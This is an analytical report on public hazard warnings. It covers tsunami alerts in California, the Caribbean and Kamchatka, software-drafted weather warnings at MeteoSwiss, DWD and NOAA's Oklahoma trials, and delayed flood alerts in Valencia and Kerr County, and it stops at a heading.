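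The earthquake that set off ShakeAlert on 5 December 2024 struck off Cape Mendocino, in northern California, at 10:44 a.m. Five minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center (2024) issued a tsunami warning for the coast from Davenport, south of San Francisco, to southern Oregon. Its first message gave a magnitude of 7.3 and forecast waves at Fort Bragg at 11:10 and San Francisco at 12:10. A second message at 11:24 lowered the magnitude to 7.0 but kept the warning in force. The centre's *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2024) cancelled the warning at 11:54. The Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025) reported that waves barely exceeded two inches and argued that the warning should never have gone out.

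Nearly five million people had received the alert by phone. The centre sends these alerts to whole weather forecast zones, so they also reached people in the hills above Berkeley, who would have been safe from any tsunami. Local officials had to work out who was in danger and move them.

According to Berkeley's own review, *2024 Tsunami Warning* (Buddenhagen, 2025), the city opened its emergency operations centre at 10:52 and began clearing the waterfront at 11:00. It published evacuation zones on a map at 11:14, phoned people in the area at 11:20 and sounded sirens with an evacuation message at 11:24. At 11:31, state officials emailed that the warning was based solely on the earthquake's magnitude and that nobody had confirmed any waves. By 11:45, everyone the city knew of had left the waterfront.

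The end of the warning was less orderly. A statewide conference call began at 11:50, but cities were not invited. Emergency managers received the cancellation by text and email at 11:54, but Berkeley sounded its sirens with the evacuation message again at 11:56. The city posted the cancellation on social media at 12:02 and phoned people with the all-clear at 12:06. The county sent a cancellation to mobile phones at 12:12, 18 minutes after the centre ended the warning.

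The fault was strike-slip, which made a dangerous tsunami unlikely but not impossible. A magnitude 7.5 strike-slip earthquake caused a devastating tsunami at Palu, Indonesia, in 2018. If the Palmer centre had waited 20 minutes to find out how the fault had moved, Fort Bragg would have had six minutes' warning instead of 21, and San Francisco would still have had 66. The case for an immediate warning is therefore strong for Fort Bragg and much weaker for the Bay Area. Jackie Caplan-Auerbach, a seismologist at Western Washington University, pointed out to Owen that such a populous region needs time to evacuate, but a watch could have started the preparations.

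Two months later, scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu did hold back a warning. On 8 February 2025, an earthquake struck south-west of the Cayman Islands. The first estimate was magnitude 8.0, and the protocol called for a warning for Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands at that size. The duty analysts saw that they had time before any waves could arrive. They also knew the local faults, and a similar earthquake there in 2018 had produced no significant tsunami. Fourteen minutes after the earthquake, they issued an advisory instead. The magnitude turned out to be 7.6, and a gauge in Mexico recorded a wave under ten centimetres high.

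The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Tsunami Science and Technology Advisory Panel Post-Tsunami Review Report* (2026), written for the agency that runs both US centres, credits the analysts with preventing unnecessary evacuations. It adds that a similar judgement in December would have greatly reduced over-evacuation and confusion in California. That seems right for San Francisco, but Fort Bragg could not have spared 14 minutes as easily.

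The analysts' reasoning also resembled JMA's in 2011, since both relied on what experts expected of a familiar fault. This worked in the Caribbean but failed in Japan. The main difference was how much harm a mistake could cause. If the Caribbean gauges had shown a large wave, the centre might still have had time to upgrade the advisory, whereas people on the Japanese coast had very little time to act on a correction.

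### Kamchatka, July 2025

The Kamchatka earthquake of 29 July 2025 had a magnitude of 8.8, and the first estimates were again too low. Kamchatka's warning centre issued a tsunami warning six minutes after the earthquake, based on an estimated magnitude of 7.0, according to its presentation *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*. That estimate was further from the final figure than Japan's had been in 2011, but it was high enough to trigger a warning. Instruments began to register waves about half an hour later.

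Hawaii had far more time, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu used it to investigate before issuing a warning. About ten minutes after the earthquake, the centre put the state under a watch, based on a magnitude of 8.0, and told emergency managers it was investigating whether Hawaii faced a threat (*Tsunami Message Number 1*, 2025). A sensor on the deep-sea floor then registered a wave of 0.9 metres, and staff compared forecasts from two computer models. They issued a warning 78 minutes after the earthquake, according to *PTWC Response as a US TWC* by the centre's director, McCreery. The first waves were still almost four and a half hours away.

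Japan first issued an advisory, 13 minutes after the earthquake. JMA raised it to a warning at 09:40 local time, after the Honolulu centre's magnitude estimate had risen to 8.7, according to JMA's report on the earthquake, *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025). The first waves reached Nemuro, in Hokkaido, at 10:16. The cautious start had used up most of the lead time, leaving people there 36 minutes between the warning and the first waves.

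The warning itself led to harm. A woman died when her car went over a cliff as she drove to higher ground, and others suffered heat exhaustion, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025), a Californian preparedness group. The highest wave recorded by a Japanese gauge was 1.4 metres, within the range for a warning, so this was not a false alert.

First magnitude estimates can be too high or too low, which makes them hard to correct with a fixed rule. A list of events from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2026) shows that an August 2025 earthquake in the Drake Passage, south of Chile, was also first estimated at 8.0 but later revised to 7.5. *The 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami Event* (Jamelot, Sarret and colleagues, 2026), a study of the response in French Polynesia, concluded that early estimates of a tsunami's source still have gaps.

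### Deciding that the danger is over

A first bulletin takes minutes, while ending an alert can take days. The times below all run from the earthquake.

| Alert | First magnitude | Final magnitude | First alert | Last alert lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, March 2011 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 3 minutes | About 51 hours |
| California and Oregon, December 2024 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Puerto Rico and US Virgin Islands, February 2025 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 14 minutes | About 97 minutes |
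| Hawaii, July 2025 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10 minutes | 19.5 hours |
| Japan, July 2025 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 13 minutes | 32 hours |
| Alaska to California, July 2025 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10 minutes | 39 hours |

A tsunami can last for many hours because waves bounce off distant coasts and undersea mountains. JMA (2025) reports that in July 2025, waves reflected from the Emperor Seamounts, in the north Pacific, started reaching Japan around midday on the first day. At the port of Tokachi, in Hokkaido, the highest wave came almost 15 hours after the first, when JMA had already downgraded the warning to an advisory. The downgrade was sound, because the wave was 71 centimetres high, within the range for an advisory. But anyone who had taken the downgrade as an all-clear could have been on the shore when that wave arrived.

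The centres therefore end alerts in steps. The Honolulu centre downgraded its warning for Hawaii to an advisory after the waves fell below warning level, about three and a half hours after they first arrived, and kept the advisory for another ten hours. The Palmer centre issued 35 bulletins over 39 hours and ended alerts for one section of coast at a time, according to the National Tsunami Warning Center's own summary. The last section included Crescent City, California, where the water in the harbour kept rising and falling until 2 August, two days after the advisory ended.

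Software could easily compare wave heights with a threshold, but telling a lull from the end of a tsunami is harder because it requires knowing which reflected waves may still arrive and which gauges to trust. In February 2025, the Caribbean advisory stayed in force longer because several gauges were out of service. A missing reading may mean a calm sea or a broken instrument, and an automatic rule that confused the two could send people back too early.

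When a tsunami centre cancels an alert, local evacuation orders can remain in force. In July 2025, the National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 19* (2025) cancelled the advisory for part of California but left the decision to return to local authorities, who may know of damaged docks or blocked roads that wave gauges cannot detect. A member of an expert panel told the Japan Meteorological Agency that municipalities in Japan also do not lift evacuation orders as soon as a warning becomes an advisory.

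That panel's 2024 report on advising people during long alerts, which JMA summarised in *長時間継続する津波に関する情報提供のあり方(報告書)概要*, recommends giving more information on how the tsunami is likely to develop, without encouraging evacuees to go home. Rescue teams need more detail because they have to decide whether to enter the danger zone. Members preferred to forecast how long high waves would continue rather than when the warning would end. Even if both forecasts gave the same number of hours, people in shelters could easily take the second as a time to leave.

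## Storm warnings drafted by software and issued by forecasters

A tsunami centre usually assesses one earthquake at a time, but a weather service may be following dozens of thunderstorms on a summer afternoon, and each dangerous one needs a warning with its own area, times and text. Forecasters generally have time to read a warning before it goes out, since they may have minutes for a thunderstorm and days for persistent rain, but they may not have time to write every warning from scratch. Several weather services have therefore built software that drafts warnings for forecasters to review.

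Forecasters approve the software's drafts before issuing them, which reduces lead time only slightly if they work quickly. The value of this review depends on what forecasters change and whether their changes improve the warnings.

### How software makes a draft

A forecast model calculates hourly rainfall for thousands of points on a grid. The raw output is too uneven to send to the public. Rainfall in one village might be above the danger level at 14:00, below it at 15:00 and above it again at 16:00, while rainfall in the next village never reaches it. Software has to turn this into warnings for a few areas, with clear start and end times.

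*Generating automatic warning proposals for forecasters at MeteoSwiss* (Beusch and Mahlstein, 2025) describes a method that the Swiss weather service was developing for long-lasting heavy rain. At each grid point, the software compares percentiles of the accumulated rainfall with thresholds and assigns a warning level. The choice of percentile determines how cautious the draft is. If 20 runs of a model gave different totals for one place, a warning based on the 50th percentile would need about half the runs to pass the threshold, while one based on the 90th would need only about two.

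The software then groups the hours with substantial exceedances into potential events. For every grid point, it finds the largest rainfall total during the event, the warning level for that total and when it occurs. This reduces an hourly forecast to one map per event.

The map is still speckled, so the software merges nearby patches that have the same warning level, removes very small ones and fits the rest to MeteoSwiss's fixed warning regions. Each area's warning ends when the rainfall total peaks and starts one accumulation period earlier. For example, if the software adds up rain over 24 hours and the wettest 24 hours end at 18:00 on Tuesday, the warning runs from 18:00 on Monday to 18:00 on Tuesday. A band of rain that crosses Switzerland from west to east may leave Geneva many hours before it leaves St Gallen, so the software splits an area if its end times vary strongly and it is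 large enough to divide.

MeteoSwiss's forecasters supplied the constraints in space and time that the software uses to summarise the grid, so they influence every draft before the rain is forecast, much as ShakeAlert's designers influence alerts by setting thresholds. These settings can matter as much as any edit on the day. Removing small patches makes a map easier to read, but a small patch could be a steep valley that is about to flood. For a forecaster who sees only the draft, noticing a missing patch is harder than correcting a misplaced line. Anyone reviewing a smoothed draft therefore needs the unsmoothed forecast beside it.

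*Improvements of the object based nowcasting system TRT* (2024) describes MeteoSwiss software that tracks individual storm cells, checks each one every two and a half minutes for a sudden jump in lightning, and triggers fully automatic thunderstorm warnings. MeteoSwiss plans to have forecasters review drafts for rain that lasts a day or more, but thunderstorms allow much less lead time, so it makes sense that their warnings go out without review.

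### Germany's move from AutoWARN to RainBoW

Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has worked with software-drafted warnings for more than a decade. *NowCastMIX* (James, Reichert and Heizenreder, 2013) reports that the service's AutoWARN system generated drafts in real time, which duty forecasters assessed and could change before release. A later presentation by the same three researchers, *NowCastMIX: Automatic integrated warnings for severe weather* (2019), describes the full process. Software monitors observations, corrects model forecasts statistically and tracks storms. A component called the Status Generator combines the results into a draft, which the forecaster modifies in the Status Editor. More software then turns the edited draft into finished warnings for different customers, so the forecaster controls the content of a warning without having to write each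 version.

DWD built AutoWARN to help forecasters cope with a growing volume of data. Schröder, Reichert and Heizenreder reported in *The automated generation of weather warning proposals* (2015) that forecasters still issued every official warning manually. In their tests, the drafts allowed earlier warnings for gusts and continuous rain with similar accuracy. But each new forecast produces new drafts, many almost identical to warnings already in force, and a forecaster who has to read them all saves no time. Schröder and colleagues wanted the system to show only drafts that differed significantly from the current warnings, but found this difficult to build.

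In 2023, forecasters at the German Meteorological Service (DWD) still compared the data with a list of criteria and marked the warning regions by hand, according to *Developing a new warning system at the German Meteorological Service* (Feige, Erhardt and Hagedorn, 2023). DWD had by then started RainBoW, a programme to renew the whole system. It aims to extend warnings to seven days ahead, make them easier to understand and let users with special needs set their own criteria. A crane operator, for instance, might want a warning at a lower wind speed than the general public. Software would generate these warnings from each user's profile. No forecaster could approve thousands of personal warnings one at a time, so people would have to control them through the forecast and the rules used to generate them.

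DWD has other reasons to automate. Königer, Felsberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Ensembles to Alerts* that manual interpretation limits how often and how far ahead a service can warn, and that it makes warnings vary from one forecaster to another.

Their team has built a prototype that uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. The software calculates the probability that wind gusts will pass each warning threshold at each place, and assigns a warning level if the probability is high enough. With 20 forecasts and a cut-off of 60%, a place gets a warning if 13 forecasts exceed the threshold (65%). If only 11 do so in the next update (55%), the warning disappears, although the outlook has hardly changed.

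The prototype therefore smooths the warnings across updates. *First Results and Evaluation of Automated Wind Gust Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2025) found that smoothing increased the probability of detection, the share of real events that the warnings caught. This is encouraging, but warnings that stay in place longer may also cause more false alerts. The comparison was between smoothed and unsmoothed automatic warnings, so it does not show whether either version was better than a forecaster's warnings.

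Frost and rain need a different method because their danger depends on how long they last. The software searches each forecast separately for a complete event, such as a long spell below freezing, then combines the events it finds. In *Deriving Event-Based Warnings from Ensemble Forecasts*, Königer, Felsberg and colleagues (2025) expected the greatest improvement in mountainous areas, where valleys and peaks can have very different temperatures.

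### What is automatic in Germany in 2026

In June 2026, *Automated Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the prototype was running continuously for gusts, frost and rain and had proved stable. Königer and colleagues state that the system is a research prototype and not yet part of DWD's operational warning work, so it does not warn the German public about these hazards. They have compared its output with observations in selected cases and still plan a full statistical evaluation.

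Thunderstorm warnings are partly automated. A system called NowCastMIX combines radar, lightning, ground station and model forecast data to produce warning areas for the next 60 minutes. Debertshäuser, James and Werner (2023) explain that the system rates each storm's potential for heavy rain, hail and severe gusts every five minutes. It uses fuzzy logic, a method that can rate a storm as partly severe rather than only as severe or not severe. Bölöni, James and colleagues (2025) state in *Towards a Machine-Learning Enhanced Nowcasting Tool* that forecasters can edit the resulting areas directly.

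*Closing the gap between nowcasting and warning* (Hammelmann, Brune and colleagues, 2026) confirms that forecasters still outline thunderstorm warning regions by hand. On busy days, the workload can make the outlines inconsistent, with some forecasters drawing more detailed regions than others. DWD is now building an automatic version based on NowCastMIX. Updating every five minutes could make a warning flicker between levels before a storm arrives, so the developers smooth the levels over time and limit how quickly the start and end times can change. Early results suggest that this reduces the flicker without making the warnings less accurate.

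| Task at DWD | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Suggesting thunderstorm areas for the next hour | Automatic, and forecasters can edit the result |
| Outlining regions for thunderstorm warnings | Done by forecasters, with an automatic version in development |
| Turning marked regions into finished warnings | Automatic |
| Generating gust, frost and rain warnings from ensembles | Running continuously as a research prototype, outside official warning work |
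| Showing an automatic warning trend for up to seven days | Planned for a later stage of RainBoW |

RainBoW's first public release will mainly change what people see. Feige and the RainBoW Team (2025) report in *RainBoW's first increment* that DWD now uses four warning levels for gusts but three for rain, and that the lowest level doesn't always mean dangerous weather. The new system will use three levels for every hazard and put more emphasis on impacts and advice. It will also add an earlier thunderstorm warning based on the forecast potential for storms, because DWD now warns only once a storm has formed. The release had not yet happened by June 2026, when Feige and the RainBoW Team (2026) described the remaining design problems in *From concept to reality*, including when to send people notifications without causing alert fatigue.

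DWD has also started using an AI forecast model, AICON, in its regular operations. It produces forecasts every three hours, twice as often as before, according to WNOZ's *Bessere Wettervorhersagen dank Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a German news report from March 2026. AICON doesn't change who issues a warning, and DWD said that AI would mainly help to automate standard products and would not replace meteorologists.

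### Four years of trials in Oklahoma

The most detailed evidence on how forecasters use drafts comes from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)'s Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. In *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018) report on trials held there each spring from 2014 to 2017 with 30 forecasters, including three who returned for a second trial, and 27 emergency managers.

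Forecasters worked on live storms and on past storms replayed as if they were live. Software called ProbSevere supplied draft outlines and probabilities for severe thunderstorms, updated about every two minutes. For each dangerous storm, forecasters issued an outline that moved with it, a probability of severe weather, and a written discussion. In the last three trials, emergency managers used this information to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

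The forecasters could choose between four levels of automation, numbered separately from the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The forecaster creates everything by hand |
| 2 | The forecaster controls the outline, and software can supply other details |
| 3 | Software controls the outline, and the forecaster can change other details |
| 4 | Software produces the whole forecast |

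In 2015, forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts by hand and split the rest between levels 2 and 3. In 2016, they used level 3 for more than 80%. Usage was somewhat more balanced in 2017, but level 3 was still the most common. ProbSevere itself changed little over these years, so Karstens and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to the tools for working with it. The 2016 figure also overstates how willing forecasters were to accept the software's outlines, because some tried to adjust an outline at level 3 and the tool did not save their changes.

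Forecasters working at levels 2 and 3 were much more willing to let software track a storm than to let it judge or explain the danger. They overrode the draft's written discussion and probability trend more than 80% of the time, the storm's speed and direction 40% to 50% of the time, and the outline 10% to 20%.

Better guidance led forecasters to use the software's first estimate of the probability more often, from about 5% of the time in 2016 to about 30% in 2017. The earlier tool assumed that the probability would decline steadily, while the 2017 version predicted how it would change. Forecasters had good reason to reject the assumption of steady decline, since a growing storm becomes more dangerous before it weakens.

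Forecasters also had practical reasons for taking control. In 2015, the software produced so many small tornado outlines that forecasters often deleted them and started again. They recommended drawing tornado outlines by hand. The software could also lose track of a storm, or treat it as new, when storms merged or split. Emergency managers then lost the storm's history, which they needed for their decisions. Forecasters generally left weak storms to the software and took full control of the most dangerous ones.

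That division seems sensible and usually manageable. Forecasters in the 2016 trial said they could comfortably handle four or five outlines at once. Karstens and colleagues cite research showing that the peak number of tornado warnings a local office had in force at one time was no more than four in about 93% of cases and no more than five in about 97%. One forecaster could therefore usually manage an office's tornado warnings by hand. The exceptions are large outbreaks, when drafts would be most useful and mistakes could affect the most people.

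The researchers also built a safeguard into the 2016 tool. Every ProbSevere draft started as an advisory, and only a forecaster could upgrade it to a warning. About two-thirds of the products forecasters issued in 2016 and 2017 were warnings, but the share for individual forecasters ranged from 50% to 95%. Some of this variation must reflect the different storms they worked on. The chance of receiving a warning may also depend partly on who is on duty, a concern that is one of DWD's reasons for automating.

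In 2017, all six emergency managers surveyed gave the written discussion ten out of ten for importance, and they ranked the storm's arrival time second. Karstens and colleagues conclude that forecasters have an irreplaceable role. The survey supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured which information mattered to the managers and did not compare discussions written by people with those written by software.

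### How drafts help forecasters and add to their work

James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, measured the workload of the nine forecasters in the 2016 trial. After each session, the forecasters filled in a NASA questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The paper's summary gives an average workload of 46.6 out of 100, while its main text gives 49.9. The paper does not explain the difference, but both figures are close to the average across 237 other publications that used the questionnaire.

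Forecasters said the drafts helped them decide which storms to examine first and saved time when the tracking was good. When it was poor, they had to take over, and in 2016 they couldn't hand a storm back to the software, so a single correction could leave a forecaster responsible for a storm until its outline expired. Sometimes the software also merged two storms without notice, and the forecaster returned to find an outline and its discussion gone. During the trial, the researchers changed the tool to suggest mergers that the forecaster could accept or block. The 2017 version also let forecasters return control to the software.

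Workload averaged 58 for tornadoes, which had no automatic drafts, and 44 for severe thunderstorms, which did. Tornadoes would demand more attention in any case because they are more dangerous, develop faster and cover smaller areas, so the drafts don't explain the whole 14-point difference.

Workload also varied with the type of storm. For severe thunderstorms, the average workload rating was 39 when the storms were large and well developed, and 48 when they were scattered and short-lived. The software often failed to track the scattered storms. The averages come from only a few forecasters, whose ratings varied widely, but the pattern fits the forecasters' comments that the drafts were least helpful when there were many small storms to follow.

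Even with drafts, editing took up much of the forecasters' time. For severe thunderstorms, they issued an average of 21.5 updates per session and spent about 163 seconds on each, which adds up to almost an hour in sessions that lasted one and a half to two hours. That left limited time to study the radar, which a forecaster has to do to know whether a draft is wrong.

### Better outlooks without less work

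A larger trial in 2022 tested newer AI guidance. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups that forecast tornadoes, large hail and severe wind during live weather. Both could use NOAA's experimental Warn-on-Forecast System, an ensemble that updates every 30 minutes. One group also had a machine-learning system that estimated the probability that each storm would produce each hazard.

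Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, many of them researchers. They mapped the probability of severe weather during one-hour periods later that afternoon. These outlooks are less specific than warnings and don't tell anyone to act, so the trial tested an earlier stage of a forecaster's work.

Forecasters with the AI guidance did better for all three hazards: hail, wind and tornadoes. Flora and colleagues used a score that combines how many events a forecast catches with how often its predictions are right. With the guidance, the score was 20% to 25% higher for hail and wind and more than 50% higher for tornadoes, although there were too few tornadoes to put much weight on that result. Participants who rated the outlooks the next day also preferred those the forecasters made with the guidance, by a statistically significant margin for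 each hazard.

Forecasters with the AI guidance drew larger areas than the unassisted group on some days and smaller ones on others. On 3 May, their area for severe wind was almost ten times larger, and it correctly included north-western Ohio. On 26 May, the unassisted group's area was six times larger, and the AI-assisted outlooks identified the threatened area more precisely. The AI-assisted forecasters did badly only when the unassisted forecasters did too.

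The results for wind need some caution because reports of severe wind are unreliable. Weaker gusts can also bring down trees, and Flora and colleagues suggest that the AI may have learned to predict some of these weaker events. The participants were also probably more enthusiastic about new tools than most forecasters, and the researchers relied on the unassisted group not to look at the AI guidance on the shared website.

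The AI group reported looking at more products, not fewer as the researchers had expected, and its confidence was not significantly higher. This was partly due to the trial's design, which gave the group the AI guidance in addition to everything else. The system also displayed graphics comparing five factors for each storm with past severe storms, which helped participants understand the predictions but gave them more to read. To save time, a weather service would have to decide which older products forecasters can stop checking.

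### What makes forecasters trust the guidance

Forecasters do not seem to reject guidance just because it uses AI. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (2024), Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 US forecasters between 2021 and 2023. The researchers told 17 forecasters that a new product used AI, and called it "new guidance" for the other 12 until the end of the interview. The AI label did not lower forecasters' opinions of the product, and it made some more enthusiastic. Most were cautiously open to using AI, although several worried that it would replace them. NWS forecasters alone can issue US weather warnings, so they are responsible for the mistakes of an unreliable tool.

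*Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* (Harrison, Karstens and McGovern, 2017) reported that forecasters in the first three Oklahoma trials had difficulty understanding the software's first estimates. Karstens and colleagues wanted future tools to show how the software reached its answer, and the 2022 graphics were an attempt to do so. But an explanation helps only if the forecaster has time to read it. Flora and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also need repeated personal experience with a tool to learn when it tends to be wrong, and most participants in these trials had only a week.

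### Whether editing makes a warning better

People often argue that forecasters should approve warnings before they are issued because forecasters improve the drafts. To test this, researchers would need to score each draft and its edited version against what the storm did. The studies described here come close to that test but don't fully carry it out.

Karstens and colleagues summarise a 2015 comparison of software and forecasters, which had mixed results. The software showed potential for more reliable probabilities, meaning that about 30% of storms given a 30% chance of being severe would turn out severe. Its false alarms also covered less area. Forecasters did better on other standard measures of accuracy. This suggests that forecasters should hesitate to change the software's probability without new evidence, yet probability was one of the things they changed most often in the later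 trials.

A later three-month study compared ProbSevere's areas with official US warnings. Both covered a similar share of reported severe weather, with similar lead times. But the study included only software areas that contained a storm report or were nearest to one, so it gives little idea of how many false alerts the software would have issued on its own.

Software has also matched experts on forecasts for the next day. A student paper by McCloskey cites research from 2020 in which machine-learning probabilities for severe hail were at least as good as those from forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center. McCloskey adds that forecasters can still improve on the software by considering other information, and that machine learning has difficulty with situations unlike those in its training data. Forecasters' edits may therefore be most valuable in unusual storms, which also offer the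 fewest past cases for testing whether the edits help.

The 2022 trial showed that AI improves forecasters' outlooks, but it too leaves open whether the forecasters improved on the AI, because it didn't test the software alone. One result suggests that the AI contributed a great deal. The combined outlook of participants from outside the National Weather Service who had the AI guidance was as good as or better than the outlooks of Weather Service forecasters working without it.

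Weather services could use their own records to test whether forecasters' edits improve warnings, by comparing each draft with its own edited version. Comparing edited warnings with unedited ones would be misleading. Suppose that drafts are accurate for 80% of ordinary storms and 50% of difficult ones, and that forecasters edit only the difficult ones, raising their accuracy to 60%. Edited warnings would then be less accurate than unedited ones, even though editing improved them. DWD's AutoWARN chain already separates the software's draft from the forecaster's version, so a service with a similar system could save both and score them after each storm.

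## Flood alerts delayed by officials in Valencia and Texas

A forecaster who approves a storm warning is normally on shift, with the data on screen and the authority to send it. A flood alert telling a town to move may instead need approval from a regional minister in a meeting or a county official asleep at home. Two recent floods are the strongest evidence against requiring approval before an alert goes out. In Valencia, Spain, in October 2024, officials debated an alert for more than two hours before sending it. In Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, dispatchers waited for a supervisor's approval when water already covered a highway.

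### Valencia, 29 October 2024

The flood killed 230 people in the province of Valencia, according to El País' *La jueza rechaza el recurso de Pradas y mantiene su prueba caligráfica* (2026). Much of the evidence about the alert comes from a criminal investigation by Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in Catarroja, where some of the victims died. She is investigating Salomé Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who were the regional minister and regional secretary for emergencies at the time of the flood. An investigating judge in Spain gathers evidence before any trial, so the findings in her orders are not verdicts.

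Officials knew of the danger that morning. According to a chronology from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), the national weather service called the region's civil protection office at 07:31 to say it had raised its warning for the southern coast from orange to red, the highest level. It called again five minutes later to correct an entry that placed the red warning in the northern interior. TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025) describes footage from before 14:00 in which the head of Emergencies says the Poyo ravine worries her most, while a technician lists the towns it could flood.

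The emergency committee met at 17:00. About 20 minutes later Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, suggested using ES-Alert, Spain's cell broadcast system. El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026) reports that Ruiz concluded the region could have sent an alert then, without approval from any national authority. In a later order, described in Ferrer's *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (2026), Ruiz puts Suárez's first draft of the alert at 17:45. The draft advised people to get to high places at once and wait for further messages.

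According to the judge, the head of the provincial fire service disliked the draft, Pradas did not adopt it, and at 18:00 she suspended the meeting to think over the options. At 18:38 a technician emailed a second draft, which told people to stay at home. Suárez testified that Pradas, Argüeso and another official held this draft back because they wanted to inform the mayors first, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. Until about 19:00 the committee was mainly concerned that the Forata dam might fail. It then turned to the Poyo ravine and widened the alert to the whole province, Ara also reports.

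Pradas doubted she had the legal power to confine people to their homes. Suárez assured her she did, but the regional president's chief of staff told her that confining the whole province would be outrageous. At 19:08 officials changed "stay in your homes" to "avoid travel" in the draft. They also changed words that looked too Catalan, though they testified that this took only minutes. The alert reached phones at 20:11. According to the judge, the great majority of the victims had died by then.

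Checking the facts and operating the software took little of this time. A technician working from home needed two minutes and 36 seconds to cancel an earlier draft, validate the final text and send it. Officials spent most of the other 143 minutes after Suárez read out his draft deciding what to say, to whom and on whose authority. Valencia is therefore strong evidence against requiring approval by a committee, but much weaker evidence against requiring approval by a trained operator who can act alone.

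The long review also failed to improve the message. Levante-EMV's *La exconsellera Pradas acude al juzgado de la dana* (2026) reports that Pradas's handwritten notes included advice to keep away from river channels and go up to the first floor, but that the 20:11 alert did not tell people to go upstairs. The mayor of Carlet, a town in the province, had given her residents that advice an hour and a half earlier, according to Marco's *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado* (2026). Someone on a ground floor could follow the alert's advice to avoid travel and still drown. In La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025), Ruiz calls the alert wrong in content as well as late, because many victims died at home, in garages or in the street.

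Pradas disputes her part in the delay. Her lawyers argue that the committee had authorised both of that evening's alerts by about 19:45, when Suárez took her notes away to prepare them. If so, someone else was responsible for the last 26 minutes, but two hours had already passed since the first draft. Pradas had also said that the message was purely a matter for technicians. However, *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) describes videos, released from September 2025 onwards, that show her giving instructions on the text and asking to see the next message before it goes out. One technician testified that Pradas had ordered staff to send nothing until she authorised it, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*.

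RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (October 2026) reported that Ruiz saw "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city. Only a trial can test that conclusion. Nobody knows how many people would have acted on an alert at 17:45, but it would have reached them before much of the harm occurred.

### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

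In the early hours of 4 July, 7 to 12 inches of rain fell on a small area at the head of the Guadalupe River's south fork, most of it within three hours. At Hunt, where the river's two forks meet, the water rose 29 feet in three hours, according to The Texas Tribune's *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood*. The flood killed 108 people in the county, including 37 children, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerr County officials detail response to deadly July 4 flood*.

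The National Weather Service decides whether to issue a flash flood warning, which can reach phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA). The county decides whether to add its own alert with local advice and whether to order an evacuation. Most of the times given below come from KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, and the rest come from officials' testimony to state legislators.

| Time (a.m.) | National Weather Service | Kerr County |
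|---|---|---|
| About 3:30 | | Dispatchers start to receive calls about flooding |
| 3:36 | Flash flood warning for south-central Kerr County and part of Bandera County | |
| 3:56 | New river warning for the Guadalupe at Hunt | |
| 4:04 | Flash flood emergency | |
| 4:20 | | The sheriff first hears of the flooding |
| 4:22 | | A firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert as water covers Highway 39 |
| 5:01 | | The county sends the CodeRED alert |
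| 5:30 | | The emergency management coordinator wakes up |

The forecasters had also issued earlier warnings, more than two hours before the calls began. Their approval did not delay the official warning. The county's alert went out 39 minutes after the firefighter requested it, and dispatchers had to wait for a supervisor's approval, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026).

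Kerr County's emergency coordinator, William Thomas, was ill and off duty when the flood hit, and nobody had appointed a backup. He told legislators that his wife woke him with a call from the city asking him to mobilise, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County emergency officials were sleeping when flood hit July 4* (2025). The county judge, an elected official who heads emergency management, was also asleep, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), and was away from the county, according to AP's *Kerr County's top leaders were asleep, out of town* (2025). The county sent no wireless alerts of its own. Officials said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations, according to WTOP News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026), an Associated Press story.

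Those 39 minutes may not have caused the deaths, because a faster CodeRED alert might have reached relatively few people. Unlike WEA, CodeRED texts only people who have signed up. In four places that federal auditors examined, between 9% and 17% of residents had joined such systems. Parts of the valley also had poor phone coverage, and some people who received the Weather Service's alerts were not worried, because floods are common there.

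The county also had less data than Valencia. The river authority had once run a flood warning system, but it had fallen into disrepair. There were no working gauges near Camp Mystic, a summer camp where 27 campers and counselors died, along with the co-owner. The county also had no sirens on that stretch of river. A dispatcher with full authority to send an alert at 3:30 would still have had to judge the flooding from phone calls and the Weather Service's warnings.

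### Why officials wait

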